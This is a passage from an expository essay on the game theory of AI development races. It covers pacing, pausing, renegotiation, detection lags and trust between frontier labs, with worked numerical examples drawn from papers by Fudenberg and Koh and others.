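In the ordinary repeated game, enough patience can sustain restraint in almost every case, but here it helps very little. More patient labs care more about both the future punishment and the future prize. A prize of 100 at this discount factor is equivalent to 10 a year forever. At a discount factor of 0.99 the threshold is still only 0.25, and greater patience does not raise it further.

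Restraint is harder to sustain when the rival responds slowly. If the rival takes two years to notice that the lab has resumed racing, the lab gets two chances to win and two payoffs of 5, and restraint fails once its chance of winning exceeds about 11% a year.

### Bargains that leave the threat intact

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race with both of these features. Two states accumulate knowledge over many periods, and discoveries come at random. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every later period. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states.

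If the states ignore each other's past behaviour, they race, at least until one falls hopelessly behind. They can avoid the race with a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader passes on one older discovery for every new one it makes. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader continues its research, so the deal does not stop the dangerous technology from arriving. It does reduce accidents, because only one state is doing research and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

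Whether the deal works depends on how far the leader is ahead. In one computed case, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race because it has a good chance of catching up. A leader three discoveries ahead would rather keep its knowledge to itself because it no longer worries about the laggard. The deal works in that case only when the gap is two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect.

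If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the same case, no gap works. A larger penalty therefore makes the deal easier, whereas a larger prize made grim trigger fail in the laboratory game. This is because the leader in the deal is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the more it fears losing, the more it will give up for that certainty. Two labs that both hold back have no such certainty, so a larger prize only tempts them to race.

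Paying the laggard cash often fails to sustain restraint where sharing knowledge succeeds. Under a cash deal, the gap keeps growing until the leader can stop paying without provoking a serious race. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before that point. The leader foresees that in turn, so the deal unravels by backward induction. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat. For some parameter values, a knowledge-sharing deal can survive even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, mainly when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do great harm. Cash does work for some parameter values, including some where sharing knowledge fails.

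One proposed historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up seeking them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. At least one historian disputes that the United States saw the treaty as such a bargain, though states without the bomb did insist on something in return.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a game that ends as soon as somebody deploys, so a threat to resume racing cannot sustain restraint. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the follower gets nothing, wins a prize *V* with probability π. With probability 1 − π, a disaster occurs and both sides lose *D*. The leader therefore expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so a state prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. This explains the earlier result that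 the size of the disaster deters nobody.

With a cost of 10, a disaster of 100, an even chance of success and a prize of 60, the leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −50. Each side would therefore rather be first, even though the leader expects a loss. The paper calls the range of prizes where this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 20 to 120, and a larger disaster widens it. A state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's chance of success is only 40%, while its own is still 50%, it would rather deploy first for any prize above zero.

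These comparisons assume that the rival will deploy if the state does not, and the paper explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as the default. If both states held off, each would get 0, which is better than −30, so a state inside the suicide region would wait if it trusted its rival to wait. The model shows how bad the outcome can be once everyone expects a race, but finding out whether other expectations are possible requires a model in which each side can see the other slow down and respond.

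### "Cooperating against Catastrophe"

Fudenberg and Koh provide such a model in a paper dated 24 September 2026. They ask when profit-maximizing firms would slow down without a government making them, a question they take from a call earlier that month by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to pace the development of frontier AI.

Each firm's capability is the sum of its past development speeds. Safety research advances at speed *g*, which is slower than full-speed development. Once the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, disaster occurs at a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain ahead of safety research until it catches up. Disaster matters to the firms only because it permanently ends both firms' profits.

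Before a disaster, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller amount, β. Development has no direct cost, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. A firm can pause and resume development at any time, whereas in the same economists' *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart.

The analysis compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever has happened. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when, if ever, to pause and wait for safety research or its rival. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, both develop at speed *g*, so neither runs any risk.

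Both profiles consist of Markov strategies, meaning that each firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the state of safety research, not on who did what to bring them about.

The hazard may change as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety line the same value as the actual hazard does. Their first theorem gives two cutoffs for this number, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which separate the low, intermediate and high risk described earlier.

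The cutoffs measure the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms pace instead of racing, each firm's profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because it loses the benefit of its own faster development but is harmed less by its rival's. If a leader paces while its rival keeps racing, the leader's profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α. Slowing down is worthwhile when it reduces the hazard by more than it reduces growth.

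In the worked example, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3, safety advances at speed 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. From a starting point level with safety, joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 per unit of current profit, and joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), about 0.345. The table adds a lower and a higher hazard. Its fourth column covers a leader so far ahead that the rival never catches up.

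| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Pace while the rival races | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so trust would not help. At 0.9, both prefer pacing together, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing too. This is the coordination game again, except that the firms can watch each other.

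Labs that can observe each other need less trust to slow down. Suppose the leader and safety research are both at 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff is then about 0.370 if the follower also slows to that pace, and 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing from a tie. Racing from the start gives the leader 0.345, so it should slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to do the same. In the comparable one-shot game, a lab had to be two-thirds sure, because it could not reverse its choice.

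Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing always remains an equilibrium at some hazard levels, even if safety research is almost as fast as full-speed development.

The unit of time in the example is arbitrary. If a unit is thirty years, firms discount profits at 10% a year and the hazard is 3% a year, but profits grow by only about 3% a year even when both firms race. If a unit is one year, profits multiply by 2.7 each year in a joint race, and the lower cutoff of 0.5 means that firms would keep racing together until the chance of disaster exceeded 39% a year. Firms tolerate this much danger because the example counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily.

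### Punishing a departure from pacing

So far, the firms have responded only to the current state of the race. If they can also respond to the past, they can use strategies such as grim trigger. But if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level with safety race for ever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, so no threat or promise can sustain restraint. The discounting condition is demanding. With the example's growth rates, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5, so a discount rate of 3 and a hazard below 0.5 do not meet it. In that case permanent joint pacing is still impossible, but this result does not rule out partial restraint.

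The same theorem limits how likely disaster can be in any equilibrium. A firm can always pause, leaving its rival in control of the danger. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has reason to avoid one, which guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff. Because a firm is guaranteed this minimum later, it can guarantee itself slightly more earlier, and repeating the argument raises the minimum further. No equilibrium can make disaster so likely that the firms would get less than this. The result requires a discount rate above α and safety research that moves at more than half of full speed, so it does not cover the worked example, where safety research moves at exactly half.

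One result covers more general profit functions. It assumes that a firm's own development raises its profit by at least a proportion α, that its rival's development never raises its profit, and that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Under these assumptions, permanent joint pacing is a subgame-perfect outcome if and only if each firm prefers pacing together to racing together at every level of capability the firms would pass through. The firms can sustain it with grim trigger, pacing until one of them deviates and racing forever afterwards.

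The threat to resume racing is credible because the hazard has a ceiling, which ensures that a firm always does best by racing if its rival will race for ever. The ceiling also makes mutual racing the worst equilibrium for both firms, so no credible punishment is harsher. The result as stated does not cover the worked example, whose hazard rises without limit, but a constant hazard of 0.9 fits the assumptions and gives the same payoffs. A firm that abandons joint pacing then gets at most 0.345 instead of 0.40.

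At a hazard of 1.2, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium. If its rival keeps racing, a leader does better to slow down for a while, because avoiding the danger is worth more than keeping the lead. The threat "if you race, I will race for ever" is therefore no more credible than B's threat to sabotage at a loss. Pacing can still be sustained because it does not depend on that threat. A firm that pulls ahead loses more from the added danger than it gains in profit, and its rival responds only by catching up and pacing again.

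The threat of an all-out race can sustain risky arrangements as well as safe ones. For a constant hazard between the two cutoffs and sufficiently patient firms, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but both run the risk of disaster.

### Progress that the rival cannot see

The threat to race again takes effect only after the rival notices a departure. In the variant with a detection lag, a new system stays hidden, and earns no profits, for a fixed time *L*. A firm that races in secret for that long builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The lead is permanent because the rival can then do no better than match the firm's pace.

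When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. Above the higher cutoff, it survives any lag, since each firm can pace without checking on the other. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard has a suitable ceiling, pacing is possible only up to some maximum lag. With the other numbers of the worked example, the maximum is about 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 for a constant hazard of 0.6. If the unit is a year, the firms can tolerate about seven months of secrecy when the hazard is near the top of the range and about one month when it is near the bottom.

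Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before they release anything. Rivals then learn of that progress sooner, which reduces what a firm can gain by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an embedded evaluator, an outside body such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that follows a company's work from within. Developers' pledges to admit such evaluators therefore have strategic value in addition to the value of finding faults. Revealing progress helps only in the middle range of hazards, because transparency cannot help firms that would rather race together anyway.

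*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, attaches a similar condition to promises about release dates. Two firms improve their models over time, and whichever releases first takes the larger share of the market. In Qi's example, a model's quality approaches its maximum as 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup> after *t* years, and firms discount at 10% a year. A firm with no competitor would release after about 2.4 years. If the first of two firms gets 60% of the market, releasing first becomes worthwhile after about 0.7 years. According to Qi, voluntary commitments to wait can hold as a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are public and others can detect a breach.

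### Would both firms keep racing?

Subgame perfection rules out punishments that one lab would gain by abandoning alone, but not punishments that both labs would gain by abandoning together. Under grim trigger, a single year of racing leaves both labs with 2 a year from then on, when they could have 4. After a year of that, one lab might reasonably propose returning to restraint, and the other would gain by agreeing. If both labs expect this, the punishment lasts a year at most. A lab that races gets 5 now and is soon back at 4, so the threat is much weaker, and it disappears if the labs would return to restraint immediately.

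Economists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if it avoids this problem. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin's weak version requires that an equilibrium never lead to a situation that both players would rather swap for another in the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this test because both labs prefer the years before the breach to the years after it.

Farrell conjectured in 1983 that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could not survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, and then Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, showed that it can if the punishment does not hurt both players. Suppose Lab 1 has raced. It must now restrain for a year while Lab 2 races, and after that both restrain again. During that year Lab 1 gets 0 and Lab 2 gets 5, which is more than Lab 2 gets under mutual restraint,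 so Lab 2 does not want to call off the punishment.

Lab 1 must also be willing to accept the penance. If it races instead, it gets 2 rather than 0 this year, but it must do penance the next year and loses 4 then. It therefore accepts if 4δ is at least 2, so the discount factor δ must be at least one half, compared with one third for grim trigger. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have an efficient equilibrium of this weakly renegotiation-proof kind. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's original proofs by using slightly stricter conditions, so the general approach still stands.

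Penance is harder to arrange in a race that somebody can win, because Lab 1 must pause for a year while Lab 2 races alone and might finish. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 100 for the winner and nothing for the loser, one year of penance deters racing only if the chance of winning in a year is below about 9%, compared with 24% under grim trigger. A longer penance would deter more, but never more than grim trigger.

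A known last year can also undermine restraint. The two-year plan described earlier sustained restraint in the first year through the threat of racing in the second. But if a lab did race in the first year, then in the second year both labs would still prefer the payoff of 4 from restraint to the 2 from racing, so they could agree to restrain. The threat would therefore no longer deter racing in the first year. Prospects are better in longer games. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that as the horizon grows, the payoffs that survive renegotiation either shrink to a single point or lie along the efficient frontier, where neither player can gain without the other losing.

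Renegotiation undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model less than it undermines grim trigger. With their basic profit function, the forgiving pacing profile sustains joint pacing under exactly the same condition as the trigger does. If one firm pulls ahead, its rival races to catch up instead of racing forever, and the rival has no reason to agree to stop early because that would leave it behind. If the firms draw level while they are still close to safety, they wait for safety research and then pace. If they are too far ahead of safety research, both prefer to keep racing, so they have nothing to renegotiate. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, this happens beyond a distance of about 0.06, or roughly three weeks of full-speed development if time is measured in years. The version with a detection lag does rely on racing after a breach, so renegotiation is still a problem in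 the middle range of hazards, where transparency was supposed to help.

Grim trigger can reasonably be defended on the grounds that renegotiation requires each lab to believe the new agreement will last, when the old one has just failed. A lab that has caught its rival cheating may think new promises are worthless and keep racing, even though both would be better off if they could trust each other. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the satisfactory treatment of renegotiation as a longstanding challenge for the theory, and different definitions give different answers about which punishments are credible. If one AI company broke an agreement, the other would probably accept an apology for a breach it thought was accidental, but not for one it thought was planned.

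## How subgame perfection can favour stopping when firms observe each other

All the punishments so far depend on a lab being able to start racing again. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can never restart, so it cannot retaliate against a rival that carries on. Subgame perfection still limits how far the firms go if each can see what the other does.

The paper, dated 17 August 2026, starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh ask why such an agreement is hard to get and what getting one would require.

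In the model, two firms develop at the same speed until they stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can occur at a hazard rate that depends on the most advanced system so far, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, no disaster can occur and each keeps earning from what it has built. The model fits, for example, a threshold that nobody can locate in advance and only further development can cross, past which an AI escapes control or helps somebody build a deadly pathogen.

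### Why nobody passes the ceiling

Suppose Lab 2 has stopped and Lab 1 has not. If Lab 1 develops for a little longer, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. It should continue while the percentage gain per unit of time is larger than the hazard. The ceiling is the level of technology at which, for two equally advanced firms, the gain no longer exceeds the hazard. For example, if a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and doubles with each unit of development, the ceiling comes after about 2.3 units, when the hazard reaches 0.5.

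With perfect observation, no subgame-perfect equilibrium takes either firm past the ceiling. The proof works backwards from the last firm still developing.

If a firm reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped, continuing would risk more than it would gain, so the firm stops at once. This holds even if the rival stopped much earlier, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a weaker rival never makes further progress more valuable in percentage terms.

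If both firms are still developing at the ceiling, Lab 1 does not continue in any equilibrium. If it stops, Lab 2 sees this and, as the only firm still developing, stops at once, which leaves Lab 1 level with its rival and out of danger. If Lab 1 continues, its best case is that Lab 2 makes no progress, since any progress by Lab 2 reduces Lab 1's profits and may prolong the danger. Even in that case, going past the ceiling is worse for Lab 1 than stopping.

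The argument relies on Lab 2 doing what is best for it once Lab 1 has stopped, whatever Lab 2 planned or announced beforehand.

### How high the ceiling can be

A ceiling limits the race, but developing up to it can still be dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm earns its share of the market times a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate of 0.3. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, the ceiling comes after 1.0 unit of development, and the chance of a disaster before they reach it is 22%.

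If a lead of one unit gives a firm 73% of the market, each firm also develops to take customers from the other. The ceiling moves to about 3.5 units, where the hazard is 0.8, and the chance of a disaster before reaching it is 78%. Two firms with a binding contract would still stop after 1.0 unit, since they cannot both gain customers from each other.

In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, at least one firm also reaches a floor, the point where it would stop if its rival had never started. In the example, the floor is about 1.9 units, with a 44% chance of disaster. The firms either both stop at the ceiling or stop at different times below it, because if they were about to stop together below it, either would do better to let the other stop and then go a little further alone.

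### The threat to race on regardless

Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler case for the rest of their analysis. The hazard is a constant 1, so a race that lasts one unit of time ends in disaster 63% of the time. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's development erodes them at 0.25, and firms discount the future at 0.1. Since the hazard already exceeds the firm's own gain, the firms start at the ceiling. (The paper also requires the discount rate to exceed the difference between 0.5 and 0.25, which these numbers do not satisfy. The values are finite anyway, because the hazard is larger than the firm's own gain.)

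If both firms race for ever, profits grow at a rate of 0.25, while discounting and danger together reduce their value at a rate of 1.1. Racing is therefore worth 1/(1.1 − 0.25), or about 1.18, per unit of current profit. If a firm stops and its rival never does, its profits shrink at a rate of 0.25 and it faces the same danger, so it gets 1/(1.1 + 0.25), or about 0.74. If both stop now, each gets 1/0.1 = 10.

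These formulas imply that universal racing is a Nash equilibrium, though the paper does not put it this way. Suppose each firm plans to race forever whatever the other does. Against such a rival, a firm gets 1.18 from racing. It loses by stopping at any date, because stopping is worth only 0.74 per unit of the profit it has by then, so neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.

But the equilibrium depends on the threat "I will race even if you stop", which neither lab would carry out. Once Lab 1 has stopped, Lab 2 gets 10 by stopping too and only 1.67 by racing forever. Even a short delay lowers its payoff by about 5 per unit of time. Lab 1 can foresee this, so it stops and gets 10 instead of 1.18. In the only subgame-perfect outcome, both labs stop immediately. Lab 2's plan to race against a restrained rival failed for the same reason in the two-step game.

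This result depends on the hazard exceeding a firm's own gain from development. The next table compares the paper's case with an invented one where the hazard is 0.45.

| Hazard | Both race for ever | Stop alone while the rival races | Both stop now | Race on after the rival stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 10 | 1.67 |

At a hazard of 0.45, both firms would much rather stop together than race together. But if one firm stopped, the other would race on, for a payoff of 20 rather than 10, so the threat to race regardless is credible. Both firms race for ever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, which makes a disaster certain. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, and observing each other does not lead them to stop.

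For a fast-growing company, stopping is the better choice only when the risk of disaster is very high. If its own development doubles its profits every year, it will stop after a rival does only when the chance of disaster exceeds 50% a year, partly because here too a disaster counts only as lost profit.

### When a stop takes time to notice

A lab could abandon its next model months before its competitors found out. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay, at a detection rate ω. The average delay is 1/ω, or two units of time when ω is 0.5.

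Subgame perfection is of little use here, because a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing, and games with hidden moves have few subgames. Game theorists instead use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies. A firm's choice must be optimal given its beliefs at every point where it might have to choose, and those beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

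Suppose Lab 1 thinks it equally likely that Lab 2 stopped at the start and that it will never stop. At a detection rate of 0.5, Lab 1 has a 37% chance of hearing nothing for two units of time if Lab 2 has stopped, and is certain to hear nothing if it has not. After two units of silence, Lab 1 must therefore lower its probability of a stop to 27%. If Lab 1 instead hears of a stop that Lab 2's strategy ruled out, Bayes' rule does not determine when Lab 1 should think it happened. The definition requires only that Lab 1 believe the stop happened at some earlier date. In the example with a hazard of 1, the exact date does not matter, because a firm whose rival has stopped always does best to stop at once.

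A firm that stops first earns less, and the danger continues until its rival learns that it has stopped and follows. Only then is the firm's position worth 10 times its remaining profit. The value of stopping first is (1 + 10ω)/(1.35 + ω), where ω is the detection rate. This is 0.74 when the rival never finds out, 3.24 when ω is 0.5, and close to 10 when detection is almost instant. It exceeds 1.18, the value of racing, when ω is above 1/15.

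If detection is no faster than this, racing for ever is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It involves no empty threat, because each firm would stop as soon as it heard that the other had, but the news would come too late to make stopping first better than racing. At the threshold the average delay is 15 units, and the rival hears before a disaster only one time in 16. Stopping first is still as good as racing at these odds because the payoffs in this example are so lopsided.

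In general the threshold is rα/(λ − α + β), where *r* is the discount rate, α the firm's own gain from development, β its loss to the rival and λ the hazard. A higher discount rate or a larger gain raises the threshold, so firms need faster news before they will stop. A higher hazard or a larger loss to the rival lowers it, because both make a race worth less.

Both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium at any detection rate, because a firm that believes its rival has stopped wants to stop too. When detection is slow, the game therefore no longer has a single outcome and is again a coordination game.

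### Waiting for the other firm to go first

When the detection rate exceeds 1/15, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium both firms stop in finite time. Each firm would still rather stop second, because it can keep improving its product until it detects that its rival has stopped, while the rival loses ground. At a detection rate of 10, a firm that stops first expects a payoff of 8.90, and one that is still developing when its rival stops expects 9.53.

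This is a war of attrition, a model that John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974 in a paper on conflicts between animals. Two rivals want the contest to end, but each waits for the other to give up. Here, both firms lose about 7.5 per unit of time while both keep developing. The reward for stopping second is 0.63 at a detection rate of 10 and only 0.07 at a rate of 100, so with fast detection neither firm can sensibly hold out for long.

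Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected distance past the ceiling is at most proportional to the average delay, provided detection is fast enough. With the numbers above, their bound applies once the detection rate is higher than about 18, which means an average delay of under three weeks if the unit of time is a year. An average delay of one week limits the expected overshoot to about five months, and one day limits it to about 15 days. These limits cover every equilibrium, and the actual overshoot could be much shorter.

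### Rivals who may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh now add a chance, small or large, that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Kreps and Wilson resolved the chain-store paradox in the same way, by adding a chance that the chain always fights. Fudenberg and Koh call a rival that never stops a "crazy type", but a firm that saw less danger could behave the same way. For example, a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.45 instead of 1 would also keep racing after its rival had stopped.

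The next table gives Lab 1's payoffs at a detection rate of 0.5. In the first two rows, a rational rival keeps developing until it hears that Lab 1 has stopped. In the last two rows, a rational rival stops immediately.

| Lab 1's plan | Rival is rational | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Race for ever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stop at the same time as a rational rival | 10 | 0.74 |
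| Keep developing until news of a stop arrives | 5.45 | 1.18 |

When a rational rival would wait for news, stopping first instead of racing gives Lab 1 a gain of 2.07 if the rival is rational and a loss of 0.44 if the rival never stops. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational exceed 0.44/2.07, or about 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%.

Even when a rational rival would stop immediately, Lab 1 might prefer to wait for confirmation. By stopping without it, Lab 1 gains 4.55 if the rival is rational and again loses 0.44 if it is not. Stopping without confirmation is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.096, a probability of about 9%.

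If the odds are below 0.096, rational firms race for ever in every equilibrium, even when both firms happen to be rational and would have preferred to stop together. Between 0.096 and 0.211, rational firms stop at once in one equilibrium and race for ever in another, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Above 0.211, universal racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm that expected it would do better to stop first.

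Even in the high-trust zone, each firm can keep racing in the hope that the other will stop first. The probability that two rational firms both race for ever is at most (0.211/*o*)², where *o* is the odds each firm gives to the other being rational. This bound is 4.4% if each thinks the other 50% likely to be rational, and 24% if each thinks this 30% likely. The zone also always has an equilibrium in which the rational firms stop immediately.

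Rational firms stop when they trust each other, but firms that aren't rational never stop. If each of two firms is 50% likely to be rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one races until a disaster happens, even in the best equilibrium. If each is 90% likely to be rational, that chance is still 19%.

The thresholds of 9% and 17% are much lower than the two-thirds confidence that a lab needed in the one-shot coordination game, but they apply to a very dangerous race, in which stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. At a hazard of 0.6, with the other numbers the same, there is a single threshold of 38% and no range in which both outcomes are possible. If firms think their rivals are less likely than that to be rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, and above the threshold universal racing fails.

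### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster news of a stop helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. It also helps a firm that waits to see whether its rival has stopped, because the wait is shorter and less dangerous. If waiting becomes too attractive, rational firms will no longer stop together without confirmation.

The next table shows both effects for a firm that puts the odds of a rational rival at 0.09, a probability of about 8%.

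| Detection rate | Average delay | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Outcome for rational firms at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.078 | 0.349 | Stop together, or race for ever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.139 | 0.124 | Race for ever |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.086 | Universal racing is not an equilibrium |

When detection is slow, a firm that waits to confirm its rival has stopped develops alone for a long time at high risk, so stopping together is better. Once the detection rate reaches about 0.43, waiting becomes better and firms no longer stop together. Detection is fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first only at a rate of about 1.79. Even at a rate of 2, the guarantee is weak, because the paper's bound still allows a probability of up to 90% that two rational firms race for ever.

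Fudenberg and Koh present this as a warning that faster detection alone may not solve the coordination problem. The warning is correct, but the worst case occurs only for a narrow range of beliefs. Their formulas imply that, in this example, faster detection can move firms that might have stopped together into the low-trust zone, where they race for ever in every equilibrium, only if each thinks the other is between 7% and 12% likely to be rational. If the probability is higher, faster detection can still rule out a joint stop, but universal racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm that expected it would do better to stop first. If the probability is lower, a joint stop was impossible even with slower detection. At a hazard of 0.6 the range is 34% to 42%, which is still narrow but covers more plausible levels of trust.

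Information can also be harmful in races where nobody can choose to stop. In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) study rivals who choose a level of safety once and may or may not know each other's capabilities. Rivals compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and choose less safety when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities raises the overall risk only when a small lead is nearly enough to win.

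### Restarts, more firms and danger that lasts

Fudenberg and Koh justify the assumption that a stop is final by arguing that rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisation is costly. This argument fits a company that closes its frontier programme better than one that pauses a training run and keeps its staff and data centres. If firms can restart, the proof of the ceiling no longer works as it stands, because a firm left developing alone can't assume its rival will stay where it is. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

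In the example with a hazard of 1, a joint stop would probably survive the possibility of restarts, because a firm that restarted would risk more than it gained even if its rival did nothing. High hazards also rule out universal racing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can resume whenever they like. The greater difficulty is that partial progress on safety could undo the stop. If safety research reduced the hazard from 1 to 0.45 after both firms had stopped, each would gain by restarting alone. Both would then race again, and a disaster would be certain as long as the hazard stayed at 0.45.

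The proof of the ceiling extends to any number of firms. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that the others will see it stop, and that each of them can reason the same way about the firms that have not yet stopped. But the results on delay and trust cover only two firms, and trust is harder to sustain among more. If each of five labs is independently 90% likely to be willing to stop, there is a 59% chance that all five are willing.

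The hazard may also grow with the number of firms still developing. In an extension that allows for this, the ceiling depends only on the hazard that one firm creates alone. For example, if one firm creates a hazard of 0.45, two create 0.9, and the gain from development is still 0.5, there is no ceiling, because the last firm left would carry on. This is true even though the two firms together face a hazard far above their gain.

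In another extension, the hazard stays for ever at the level it had when the last firm stopped. A firm then weighs its gain from further development against a permanent increase in danger, and the result depends on how quickly the hazard grows. With a gain of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard that grows at a rate of 1 lowers the ceiling from the point where the hazard is 0.5 to the point where it is 0.1. If the hazard grows at only 0.4, there is no ceiling. A constant hazard also gives no reason to stop, since stopping would not reduce it. Stolen or openly released models may pose this kind of danger, because they remain in use after development stops.

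## Forward induction and the outside option

Under forward induction, a player assumes, for as long as the evidence allows, that the other player's earlier choices were rational, and infers from them what the other will do next. A lab that sees its rival make a move the theory ruled out therefore looks for a reason behind the move before treating it as a mistake.

According to *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme's (2002) survey of equilibrium theory, backward induction assumes that rational players look ahead and pursue their goals "no matter what happened in the past". Forward induction treats past actions, wherever possible, as parts of a "grand plan". If a lab has just turned down a large contract, both methods involve working out what the lab should do now that the contract is gone, but forward induction also involves inferring what the lab must have expected when it said no.

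### A sure payoff that Lab 1 turns down

Suppose Lab 1 has a choice before the coordination game between the two laboratories. It can enter the race, or it can stay out and collect a sure 3.5, which is called an outside option. If Lab 1 enters, Lab 2 sees this, and the two labs then choose at the same time whether to restrain or race. Lab 2's payoff when Lab 1 stays out does not affect the argument, so the table uses 2.

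| Lab 1's plan | Lab 2 would restrain | Lab 2 would race |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 3.5, 2 | 3.5, 2 |
| Enter and restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Enter and race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lab 1 gets 3.5 for certain if it stays out and at most 3 if it enters and races. A rational Lab 1 would therefore never enter in order to race, whatever it believes about Lab 2, so if it enters, it must intend to choose restraint. Lab 2 can infer this, and its best reply is also restraint, which gives it 4 instead of 3. Lab 1 foresees that reply and enters, and both labs get 4. Lab 2 has reason to expect restraint only because Lab 1 could have taken the 3.5, even though Lab 1 doesn't take it.

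Subgame perfection does not imply this result. Suppose both labs plan to race if Lab 1 enters. Entering then gives Lab 1 a payoff of 2, so it stays out and takes 3.5. Staying out is subgame perfect because mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium after entry, and Lab 1 cannot do better than 3.5 if Lab 2 would race. It also survives Selten's trembling-hand refinement, because a lab that entered by mistake would still do best to race if it expected its rival to race.

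Under forward induction, Lab 2's plan to race is no more credible than the empty threats in the sabotage game, because Lab 2 could justify racing only by supposing that Lab 1 had given up a payoff of 3.5 to earn 3 or less.

### How good the option has to be

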